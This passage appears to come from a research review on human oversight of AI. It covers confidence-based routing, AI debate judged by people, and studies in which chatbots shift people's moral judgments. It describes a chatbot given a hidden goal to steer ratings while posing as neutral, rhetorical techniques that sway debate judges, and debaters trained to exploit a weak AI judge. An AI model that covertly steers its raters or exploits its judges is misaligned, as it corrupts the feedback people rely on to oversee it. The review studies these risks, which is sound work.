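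Real routers captured almost none of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. The confidence measures weren't informative enough. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

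Routing by confidence also tends to miss errors that the AI makes consistently. Three routing methods each missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the datasets about deception and unsafe actions, but only 3 or 4% on the other datasets. For unsafe household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time, so the router chose that answer over correct ones from people.

Even the successful fact-checking system has this weakness. The AI made about 236 errors, 111 of them in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were in sentences the AI was confident about, so no rater could catch them. A developer could also send raters a random sample of the confident verdicts, which would at least show how common such errors are.

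### When the answer key is someone else's preference

In one of the eight datasets, which has 800 items, raters read part of a conversation and choose the better of two AI replies. Unlike the other answer keys, this one records which reply the person in the original conversation preferred, so a rater who honestly prefers the other reply counts as wrong.

In one item, the user asked whether music can have bad effects, for instance on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The original participant and all three unaided raters preferred this reply. Both assistants objected that the question about the movie was unprompted, and all six assisted raters chose the other reply, which the study counts as six errors. The assistants' objection was reasonable given the text they had, but neither they nor the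 raters could see the earlier part of the conversation, where the movie may well have come up.

Shi and colleagues note that, because of the missing context, a disagreement with the original participant can't establish a reasoning error. The overall results on this dataset are consistent with this, since agreement with the original preference was close to the 50% expected by chance. On the test items, the human answer matched that preference 46.1% of the time without assistance, 50.2% with candidate answers and 44.7% with smaller questions. Sonnet matched it 53.4% of the time and Gemini 48.8%.

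Accuracy when the model is wrong can be misleading with a key like this. If the key were completely random, raters who began copying the model would agree with the key more often when the model did and less often when it didn't, while their overall score stayed at 50%. This would look like over-reliance even though their judgments had not become worse. On preference items, the measure therefore shows that raters have moved toward the model, but not whether they were right to do so. These items make up a fifth of the study, so the overall drop in corrections from about 36% to about 21% is not purely a rise in mistakes.

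A second example shows how such a move can look like reflection. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. One reply addressed that specific point and ended with a question, and the other began with generic reassurance. Unaided raters all chose the first, as the original participant had. Three other raters worked through a series of smaller questions generated by Gemini, such as which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy. Gemini also filled in answers that favored the second reply, and all three raters chose it. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the unaided raters. Shi and colleagues comment that the steps read like deliberation but only restated the model's preference. They picked this example because the effect was unusually large, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that extra time and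 a sequence of reasons don't establish that a rater has reflected.

### What carries over to moral rating

Many moral verdicts depend on facts, such as whether a set of instructions would really help someone make a weapon or how many years a transplant would add. The fact-checking design applies directly to these factual questions. A developer can show raters quotations without a verdict, plant some factual errors, and measure how often the raters catch them. The over-reliance results suggest hiding the assistant's conclusion from raters at least until they have recorded their own.

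The moral part of a verdict has no answer key, and Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as an area where there may be no good way to obtain one. Researchers can still measure steering by randomly choosing which verdict the assistant gives. This would show how far raters' moral verdicts shift in response to a model, but not whether they improve.

Quotations may be less safe in moral rating than they seemed in fact-checking. A rater checking whether a sentence is accurate can look up the evidence independently. In a moral dispute, every quotation can be accurate and the selection can still favor one side, as when an assistant mentions only the years of life a transplant would add and never how long a patient has waited. The fact-checking study didn't test slanted selections. Showing quotations for several positions and varying which ones appear would be a reasonable adaptation, but none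 of these studies tested it on moral questions.

Routing by confidence carries over least well to moral questions. The fact-checking AI's confidence score measured how often it repeated the same verdict. This was informative because Jain and colleagues could check the verdicts against an answer key and see that consistent ones were usually right. Repeating the same moral verdict 50 times out of 50 shows only that the model's verdict is stable. If a developer consults raters for their authority, in Coyne's sense, sending them only the questions on which the model's verdicts vary would leave the model to decide the rest.

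## Human judges who hear two AIs debate

The fact-checkers who saw one AI argument for each answer did not over-rely on either, but their accuracy did not improve. Neither argument included a reply to the other. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and each can attack what the other has said.

### Why an opponent should help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two AIs as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who won. Developers would use these decisions to train the debaters to win.

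Suppose an AI adviser says that a drug is safe and leaves out a trial in which patients died. A judge who hears only this adviser may never learn of the trial. An opposing AI that knows about the trial can win the debate by mentioning it, so leaving it out should become a losing strategy. This reasoning assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, the debate will settle into an equilibrium in which both AIs tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

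Whether the assumption holds depends on how people judge arguments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes human values as roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". It argues that only experiments on people can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning and bias.

These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges gave probabilities instead of picking a winner, so they could express uncertainty.

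Three newer studies with human judges used existing models that were told to argue for a side but not trained to win debates. The studies therefore test how people respond to two-sided argument, not whether competition makes AI systems honest.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged the truth of specific claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. General beliefs help little with such claims. For example, someone who trusts masks may still not know how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

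Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, all running on GPT-4o. The AIs could cite relevant sources, and judges could ask them questions. The study ran 448 sessions of each kind, and a session took about 11 minutes. The last two columns below are shares of all sessions, calculated from the study's figures.

| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer abandoned |
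|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Rahman and colleagues highlight a 15.2-point advantage for debate among mainstream judges, which is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself improved their accuracy by about 7 points, the same as for skeptics. About half of the gap exists because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. Among skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The two groups' gaps also did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't establish that debate's advantage depends on judges' prior beliefs.

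Judges corrected about as many wrong answers after consultancy as after debate, but they abandoned far fewer right ones after debate. A likely reason is that one debater always defends the judge's initial answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, nobody defended it, and judges gave it up about half the time.

Debate's apparent advantage also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, their accuracy would be 70%, the same as with debate. An even more reliable consultant would beat debate. So debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the consultant is.

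Rahman and colleagues also combined confidence and accuracy into a score that rises when people become surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. After debate, it rose by about 15 points in both groups. After consultancy, it fell by 12.6 points among mainstream judges and rose by 6.9 among skeptics, a change that could be due to chance. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after became 20 points more confident in their wrong answer with a consultant and 10 points more with debaters.

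Even after debate, judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25.

The study had no group that spent 11 minutes reading the same sources without an AI, so some of the 7-point gain may come from the sources and the extra time.

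### Unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which most people have only weak beliefs, such as bioprinted organs and nuclear fusion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for both statements in three short rounds. The 507 human participants each took part in one session and were not allowed to look anything up. Roughly half began with the right general belief about their topic.

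One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement said that the United States had banned such flights, and pointed to Concorde. The opponent, who had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could immediately see the problem with this reply, but other judges had only the two AIs' conflicting claims to go on.

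Three groups read a debate and then gave a new verdict. One group stopped there, while the other two went on to discuss the debate with other people or with two AIs. The table shows all three groups' verdicts from before any discussion, along with the consultancy group's verdicts.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
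| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, then discussion with AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

Carro and colleagues' main result is the significant 16-point gain in the second row. But that group started well below the others, which left more room to improve. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so 10 points is probably a better estimate. As in the COVID-19 study, people with a consultant corrected about as many errors as people with debaters, but they abandoned more right answers.

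Consultancy also raised judges' confidence the most, from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. In the debate-only group, confidence rose from 58 to 68. A developer who treated confident verdicts as reliable would therefore do worst with the one-sided adviser.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. This is weak evidence that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions.

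Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than having judges discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% that Condorcet's jury theorem predicts for three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judges in the group that discussed the debate with other people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterward.

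### Replacing the judges with models

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, the only significant gain among models that had no instructions about what to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A small open-weight model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would achieve.

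The larger models ended up far more accurate than people because they already knew most of the answers. Supervision matters most when the judge doesn't know the answer, and on those questions the models would have to rely on the debate itself.

To imitate mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under this instruction fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The models may have followed the instruction to different degrees, so we can't infer much from these figures about how a model that sincerely held a false belief would respond.

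Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. For factual claims, a developer could reasonably use whichever judge scores best on a sample with known answers. This doesn't work when raters are consulted for their authority, because a model that imitates a skeptic has no standing to decide on a skeptic's behalf.

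### Rhetoric in front of an opponent

Debate would be a poor safeguard if people chose the better speaker instead of the better case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a preregistered study with 369 people. Each person read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants knew the story only from what the debaters told them.

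The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories. They then wrote altered versions in which one side's arguments and rebuttals used a technique meant to exploit a bias. They applied each technique equally often to the right and the wrong side.

| Technique | What the altered side did | Shift toward that side (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to its first point as the standard for judging the rest | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
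| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts into legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Added another reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which techniques work. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a technique and 49.7% when its opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that difference.

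The length result may not be a bias, because the longer side gave an additional relevant reason, and giving more weight to a case with more evidence is sensible. The other techniques are better tests of style, since they left the supporting evidence essentially unchanged.

The researchers also kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the altered side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of jargon or fallacies in general. But a developer who trains debaters to win also selects for whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training improved debaters' accuracy but also taught them to exploit a weak AI judge.

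Nobody in the study heard a one-sided adviser, so we don't know whether the same techniques would have moved people more without an opponent. The experiment shows that rhetoric still affects people when there is an opponent, but it doesn't show that debate is worse than the alternatives, so "compromised" in the title is a bit strong.

A more serious problem for debate is that judges were right only 51% of the time, close to guessing, on the plain debates, which had no added rhetoric. Both debaters were told not to invent facts, so there should have been few outright lies to expose. They differed in which facts they emphasized and how they interpreted them. With only four stories and 72 readers of plain debates, the figure could be quite different elsewhere. It also averages stories of very different difficulty.

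Liu and colleagues report a large advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser opened the debate and 41% when the other side did. However, the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge favored the debater who spoke second. Showing each debate in both orders would be an easy precaution, but the debaters must write each round without seeing what the other writes in that round, because otherwise a swapped transcript makes no sense.

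Warning people about rhetoric may not be enough. About 49% of judges who read a plain debate reported noticing bias, compared with 55% of those who read an altered one. The 30% who correctly identified the altered side were less likely to choose that side, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Highly confident judges were right less than half the time.

### When the disagreement is about values

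A single adviser with a moral leaning can push everyone who consults it in the same direction. Adding an opponent should weaken that push, and studies of factual questions give some reason to expect this. In the COVID-19 study, judges changed their answer in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies. But people who keep their first answer because a debater defended it may just be keeping a quick judgment.

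Researchers could tell whether debate improved judgments in these studies because the questions had an answer key. Of the 26% who changed their answer after a debate about COVID-19, nearly two-thirds moved toward the truth. A debate about who should get a kidney has no answer key, so a researcher could not say which changes were corrections. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their 2026 study partly for this reason.

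The original argument for debate is also weaker here. An opponent can expose a false claim about how long a patient has waited. But if one debater says the younger patient would gain more years of life and the other says the older patient has waited longer, both may be telling the truth, and the judge has to decide which matters more. The detective debates suggest that people find it hard to choose between two selective but factual accounts, and that style can influence the choice.

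Two AI advocates may not argue equally well. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four models moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, then had them debate 145 of these. The models persuaded an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, more often when they argued for the side they already favored. If this also happens with human judges, a debate between two copies of one model would favor that model's opinion, even though each side gets the same number of words.

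The opinions of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, could explain the same result. It reached the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was debating, and it may well share moral leanings with the other models. When a different AI judge compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant. This makes it less likely that models write worse arguments for positions they don't favor. Human judges with a range of moral views would be a much better test.

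When models were given a description of the judge's outlook and could choose a side, they also tended to pick the one that suited the judge. A rating system should therefore assign sides at random and tell the debaters nothing about the rater.

Even when the debaters are equally skilled, the AIs still choose which considerations to raise. Each has a reason to mention whatever helps its side, which is better than having one adviser that mentions only life-years. But neither has a reason to suggest that the hospital draw lots, because that would help neither patient's case. Two copies of a model are also likely to miss the same things, such as a religious objection that rarely appears in their training data. Using different models for the two sides would reduce this problem, and people who hold each view could add arguments that the models missed.

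None of the three human-judge studies compared debaters with different leanings, gave an unaided control group equal time, or asked people again weeks later. So they can't show whether two-sided argument leads people to reflective judgments on moral questions.

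## Moral judgments that shift after talking to a chatbot

Moral questions have no agreed answers to check verdicts against, so researchers can only measure how far people's verdicts shift, in which direction and for how long. Several experiments from 2026 measured these shifts. About a third of participants reversed their verdict in one experiment, while verdicts hardly changed in others.

### A neutral coach with hidden instructions

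In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight cases of possible wrongdoing, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the act again. The conversation was about the act in four cases and about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, in the four control cases.

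The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but they also gave it a hidden goal of shifting each participant's rating. It tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and it picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. To make people stricter, it emphasized foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of the person's role. To make them more lenient, it emphasized motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone. It raised these points through questions and comparisons, and never revealed which way it was trying to move the rating.

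| Average immorality rating | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Pushed toward more lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Someone reading one of these conversations would probably see a person considering relevant points and revising a snap judgment. But the chatbot asked the same kind of polite, open-ended questions whichever way it was steering the person, so those questions don't show that it was neutral.

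The experiment is weaker evidence of steering than it first appears, because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale. People might moderate a 13-second verdict after five minutes of thought even without a push, and the control conversation, which was about pets, doesn't rule that out. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the case with no hidden goal. It would also help to push some people away from the middle, which may be harder. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. The conversations did not make people more confident, even when the researchers had instructed the AI to strengthen their views.

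### Did the shifts last, and did anyone notice?

Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people answer again, an effect called regression to the mean. Here, regression would move ratings in the same direction as the chatbot did. The main analysis counted any movement in that direction as persuasion, but in the control cases rises and falls could cancel out. Regression could therefore raise the persuasion score but not the control score.

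Teng and colleagues recognized the problem and compared cases that had started on the same side of the scale. Right after the chat, the discussed cases had moved significantly more than the controls, although the difference in the lenient direction was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045). Over the next two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 fell without any persuasion, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two conditions narrowed. The researchers tested the two intervals separately, but the useful test would compare the change from first rating to last across the two conditions.

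The claim that participants did not notice the influence is also uncertain. Because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, the researchers inferred that participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them. But someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it has an agenda. The researchers could have asked participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and in which direction.

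People also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings shifted modestly in the chatbot's direction right after the chat, but the overall effect disappeared within two weeks. If people had rethought how serious an act was, one might expect their views on punishment to change too. The mismatch suggests that some of them may have changed their immorality ratings without working out what this implied for punishment. Teng and colleagues offer another explanation, that the chatbot's instructions targeted only immorality and that people judge punishment by a separate process.

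### Two assistants with different ethics

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether assistants with different moral leanings lead people to different verdicts, in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two assistants on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (utilitarianism). Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the assistants, averaging two or three exchanges per dilemma, and gave their own verdict after each discussion.

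In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone leads to the best overall outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little to justify it, so both theories reject it. A method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013 turns the answers into two scores:

$$U = R_c - R_i, \qquad D = \frac{R_i}{1 - U}$$

Here $R_c$ is the share of harms a person rejects when both theories forbid them, and $R_i$ is the share they reject when the theories conflict. $U$ measures how much consequences affect their verdicts, and $D$ measures how readily they reject harm when consequences don't determine the verdict. Someone who rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and six of the ten beneficial ones has a $U$ of 0.3 and a $D$ of 0.86. If they later reject only three of the beneficial ones, $U$ doubles to 0.6 and $D$ drops to 0.75.

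In the second of two experiments, 274 Americans worked with the rule-based assistant, the outcome-based assistant or no assistant. The table shows their average scores in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| Assistant | Rule-based score ($D$) | Outcome-based score ($U$) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.45 | −0.59 |
| None | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Outcome-based | −0.28 | 0.62 |

This result clearly fails the first of the five checks, that different assistants lead to the same verdict. On the outcome-based score, the randomly assigned assistants moved people about equally far from the unaided group in opposite directions, leaving the two assisted groups 1.2 standard deviations apart. The unaided group didn't spend comparable time discussing the dilemmas, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the assisted groups.

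The first experiment tested whether the shifts lasted. Its 124 participants answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with an assistant a week later, and answered alone again two weeks after that. The gap between the groups on the rule-based score was close to zero at the start, 0.90 right after the discussions and 0.52 at the end. On the outcome-based score, it was 0.94 right after the discussions and 0.77 at the end. Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay", which is fair for the outcome-based score but understates the drop in the rule-based score, where the gap shrank by more than two-fifths.

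They also conclude that participants had internalized the assistants' principles. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered their answers, or a few arguments about particular cases, without changing their general outlook. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 policy proposals that the assistants had not discussed, and the results suggest a broader change. After using the rule-based assistant, people had higher rule-based scores, which were associated with less support for nearly all the policies, including both torturing terrorists and banning most private gun ownership. The estimated effects on agreement ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based assistant had no significant effect through people's outcome-based scores. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this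 difference, reasoning that rule-based thinking makes people wary of supporting a change that might be wrong, while people who focus on consequences can still disagree about what those consequences will be.

These policy effects are less certain than the shifts in moral scores. Each is the assistant's effect on people's scores multiplied by the link between those scores and policy views. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant, but the link is only a correlation. People with high rule-based scores may oppose some of the policies for other reasons, such as religious ones.

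### Reversals in the trolley problem

Moral judgments may shift without a conversation. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested a single written argument on 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, they could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the footbridge version, they could push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

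After each participant had judged the switch and footbridge cases, an experimenter reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument to it. The participant read the text aloud and judged again. The share who reversed their verdict was 32% in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

These figures don't show how much of the effect was due to AI. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group that heard a counterargument from a person, so any coherent argument might have worked as well. There was also no group that answered twice without a counterargument in between. Some people would have changed their answer anyway, as some did in the kidney study, and a move from 3 to 4 on the six-point scale was enough to count as a reversal. The procedure may also have added social pressure, since the experimenter had participants read aloud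 an argument against their own answer and then asked the question again.

People who found a case difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment, and so were people who were unsure of their answer in the switch case. General trust in AI and earlier use of chatbots made no significant difference. This is roughly what one would expect if people were weighing the argument, since someone who is unsure has more reason to reconsider. But in the footbridge case, the older adults who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the tests of cognitive ability. Some of them may have changed their answer because they couldn't think of a reply, not because they were convinced. Tamura and colleagues say that their design cannot separate a reasonable change of mind from conformity or undue persuasion.

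### When people hardly moved

Paid raters changed their judgments much less in a project that didn't give them an argument. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collected moral ratings of 21,977 actions, each set in a scene shown in an image. One action was accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated. Raters scored how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5. If a rater's score differed from an AI model's prediction by at least one point, the software asked the rater to reconfirm it. This happened for 5,284 actions, and raters changed their score in 366 of these cases, or 6.9%.

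The low figure suggests that raters don't give up a recorded moral judgment just because software questions it. It doesn't show that they would resist a model that argued with them. Reconfirming may also have been the quickest way to move on. Park and colleagues don't report whether the changed scores moved toward the model's prediction, or how many raters would have changed their score if the software had questioned scores at random.

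The model could also influence the dataset without changing any scores. When its prediction was close to a rater's score, the software asked the rater to write another action for the same image, so the model helped determine which images got more actions. Park and colleagues did not try a different model, and they say they cannot rule out that the model affected which new actions raters proposed.

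Covert arguments during ordinary chatbot use also had little effect in a political experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation shifted it by 21.

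The covert chatbot could bring up its arguments only when the topic arose, so its users may have seen few of them in eight weeks, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The 21-fold difference in effect therefore doesn't show that open persuasion is 21 times as powerful as covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world.

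This is less reassuring for AI training, because a developer can require raters to read an assistant's arguments before answering, and can pay them to do so thousands of times. Raters are therefore in much the same position as people in a survey experiment, so the larger effects are probably the better guide to how much their judgments would shift.

### What separates the large shifts from the small ones

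| Study | What people received | Own view recorded first? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Five-minute chat about each case, with a hidden push | Yes | Up 1.3 or down 0.5 on a nine-point scale |
| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | A few exchanges per dilemma with one ethical theory | No | 1.2 standard deviations between assistants |
| Tamura and colleagues | One written counterargument | Yes | 32% and 37% reversed |
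| Park and colleagues | A request to reconfirm | Yes | 6.9% changed their score |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Occasional arguments over eight weeks | Yes | 1 percentage point |
| Velez and colleagues, open | One persuasive conversation | Yes | 21 percentage points |

The measures differ too much for a ranking, but the table helps rule out some simple explanations, such as the idea that committing to an answer protects people from influence. In most of these studies, participants recorded their own view before the AI tried to change it, and many still shifted. Recording a first verdict is useful mainly because it lets a developer see how much the assistant changed that verdict.

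Length doesn't explain the pattern either, since one page of argument reversed many trolley verdicts while eight weeks of chatbot use did almost nothing. How people spend the time seems to matter more. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed in them. Telling the AI to be concise cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening its effect. But telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments made the effect much smaller.

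The same experiments suggest that an AI can change people's beliefs without being told to persuade them. A version that only provided relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, not detectably different from a version told to persuade. A developer therefore can't prevent steering just by removing the instruction to persuade, because a lopsided choice of facts may still move people in one direction. However, conspiracy theories are largely about facts, so the result may not apply fully to moral disagreements.

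People's beliefs about the AI's intent do matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in an earlier study. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more. Knowing only that an AI wrote an argument seems to matter much less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert.

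One-sidedness is the hardest factor to assess because the chatbots that produced large shifts all argued for one side at a time, and none of these experiments included a balanced version for comparison. Lyu and colleagues could easily add one by having a third group discuss each dilemma with both assistants. If that group's judgments ended up close to the unaided group's, much of the shift in the other groups would have come from hearing only one side.

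### When a good argument comes from an AI

Suppose a rater thinks it only slightly wrong for a manager to promote his relative. An AI then points out that a more capable colleague was passed over as a result, and the rater judges the manager more harshly. The AI may have contaminated the rater's judgment or improved it.

One can argue that the chatbot only improved the judgment. Whether the colleague's loss matters morally doesn't depend on who mentioned it. People get most of their moral arguments from parents, friends, books and opponents, and nobody calls the resulting judgments contaminated. Reflective judgment requires people to weigh reasons and objections, which have to come from somewhere. If every change caused by someone else's argument were suspect, the ideal rater would be a person who had never discussed anything.

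*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This view fits that distinction, because the rater can inspect the point about the colleague and reject it. There is also some evidence that people respond to the content of AI arguments, not just their source. In the conspiracy conversations, the effect depended heavily on evidence and counterarguments, and in the trolley study, trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind.

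The opposing argument is that a rater can inspect the reasons an AI gives but not the ones it leaves out. Suppose that after hearing everything relevant, the rater would give the manager's act a 6 out of 9 for immorality. An AI might move them to 8 by mentioning only the colleague's loss and the manager's duty to the company, or to 4 by mentioning only family pressure and the chance to reverse the decision. Either way, the rater could truthfully say that a good argument had changed their mind. Similarly, the hidden instructions in the Hong Kong study gave the chatbot different relevant considerations depending on which direction it was meant to push.

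A friend can be one-sided too, but a shared assistant advises every rater. The raters' verdicts may also become training data for the next model. Considerations that the first model tended to emphasize would then look to the developer like human preferences and appear to confirm the model's existing tendencies.

The disagreement arises partly because "contamination" can describe either the rater's judgment or the developer's evidence. The point about the colleague may improve the judgment but make it less useful as independent evidence of what people think. How much this matters depends on the rater's role, in Coyne's sense. A developer who wants the best-considered answer may still have gained from the exchange, if the rater also heard the other side.

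The origin of an argument is therefore not enough to disqualify a judgment. There is more reason to doubt a judgment if an equally competent assistant with a different leaning would have produced a different one. For example, people were randomly assigned to one of the two ethical assistants, so the two groups' average judgments should have matched if everyone had reflected fully. The averages were far apart, so at least one group had not reached the judgments it would hold after full reflection, however good the arguments it heard. We can't tell from the experiment which group fell short, and both may have.

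Someone might object that full reflection needn't always lead a person to the same view. A person might settle on one view after hearing the case for rules first and on another after hearing the case for consequences first, despite reflecting carefully both times. If so, the gap between the groups doesn't show that anyone reflected badly. But whoever chooses the order of the arguments would then have more power, because the order would decide the verdict even for a perfectly careful judge. A developer would have even more reason to vary the order and the assistant, and to record which order and assistant each rater had.

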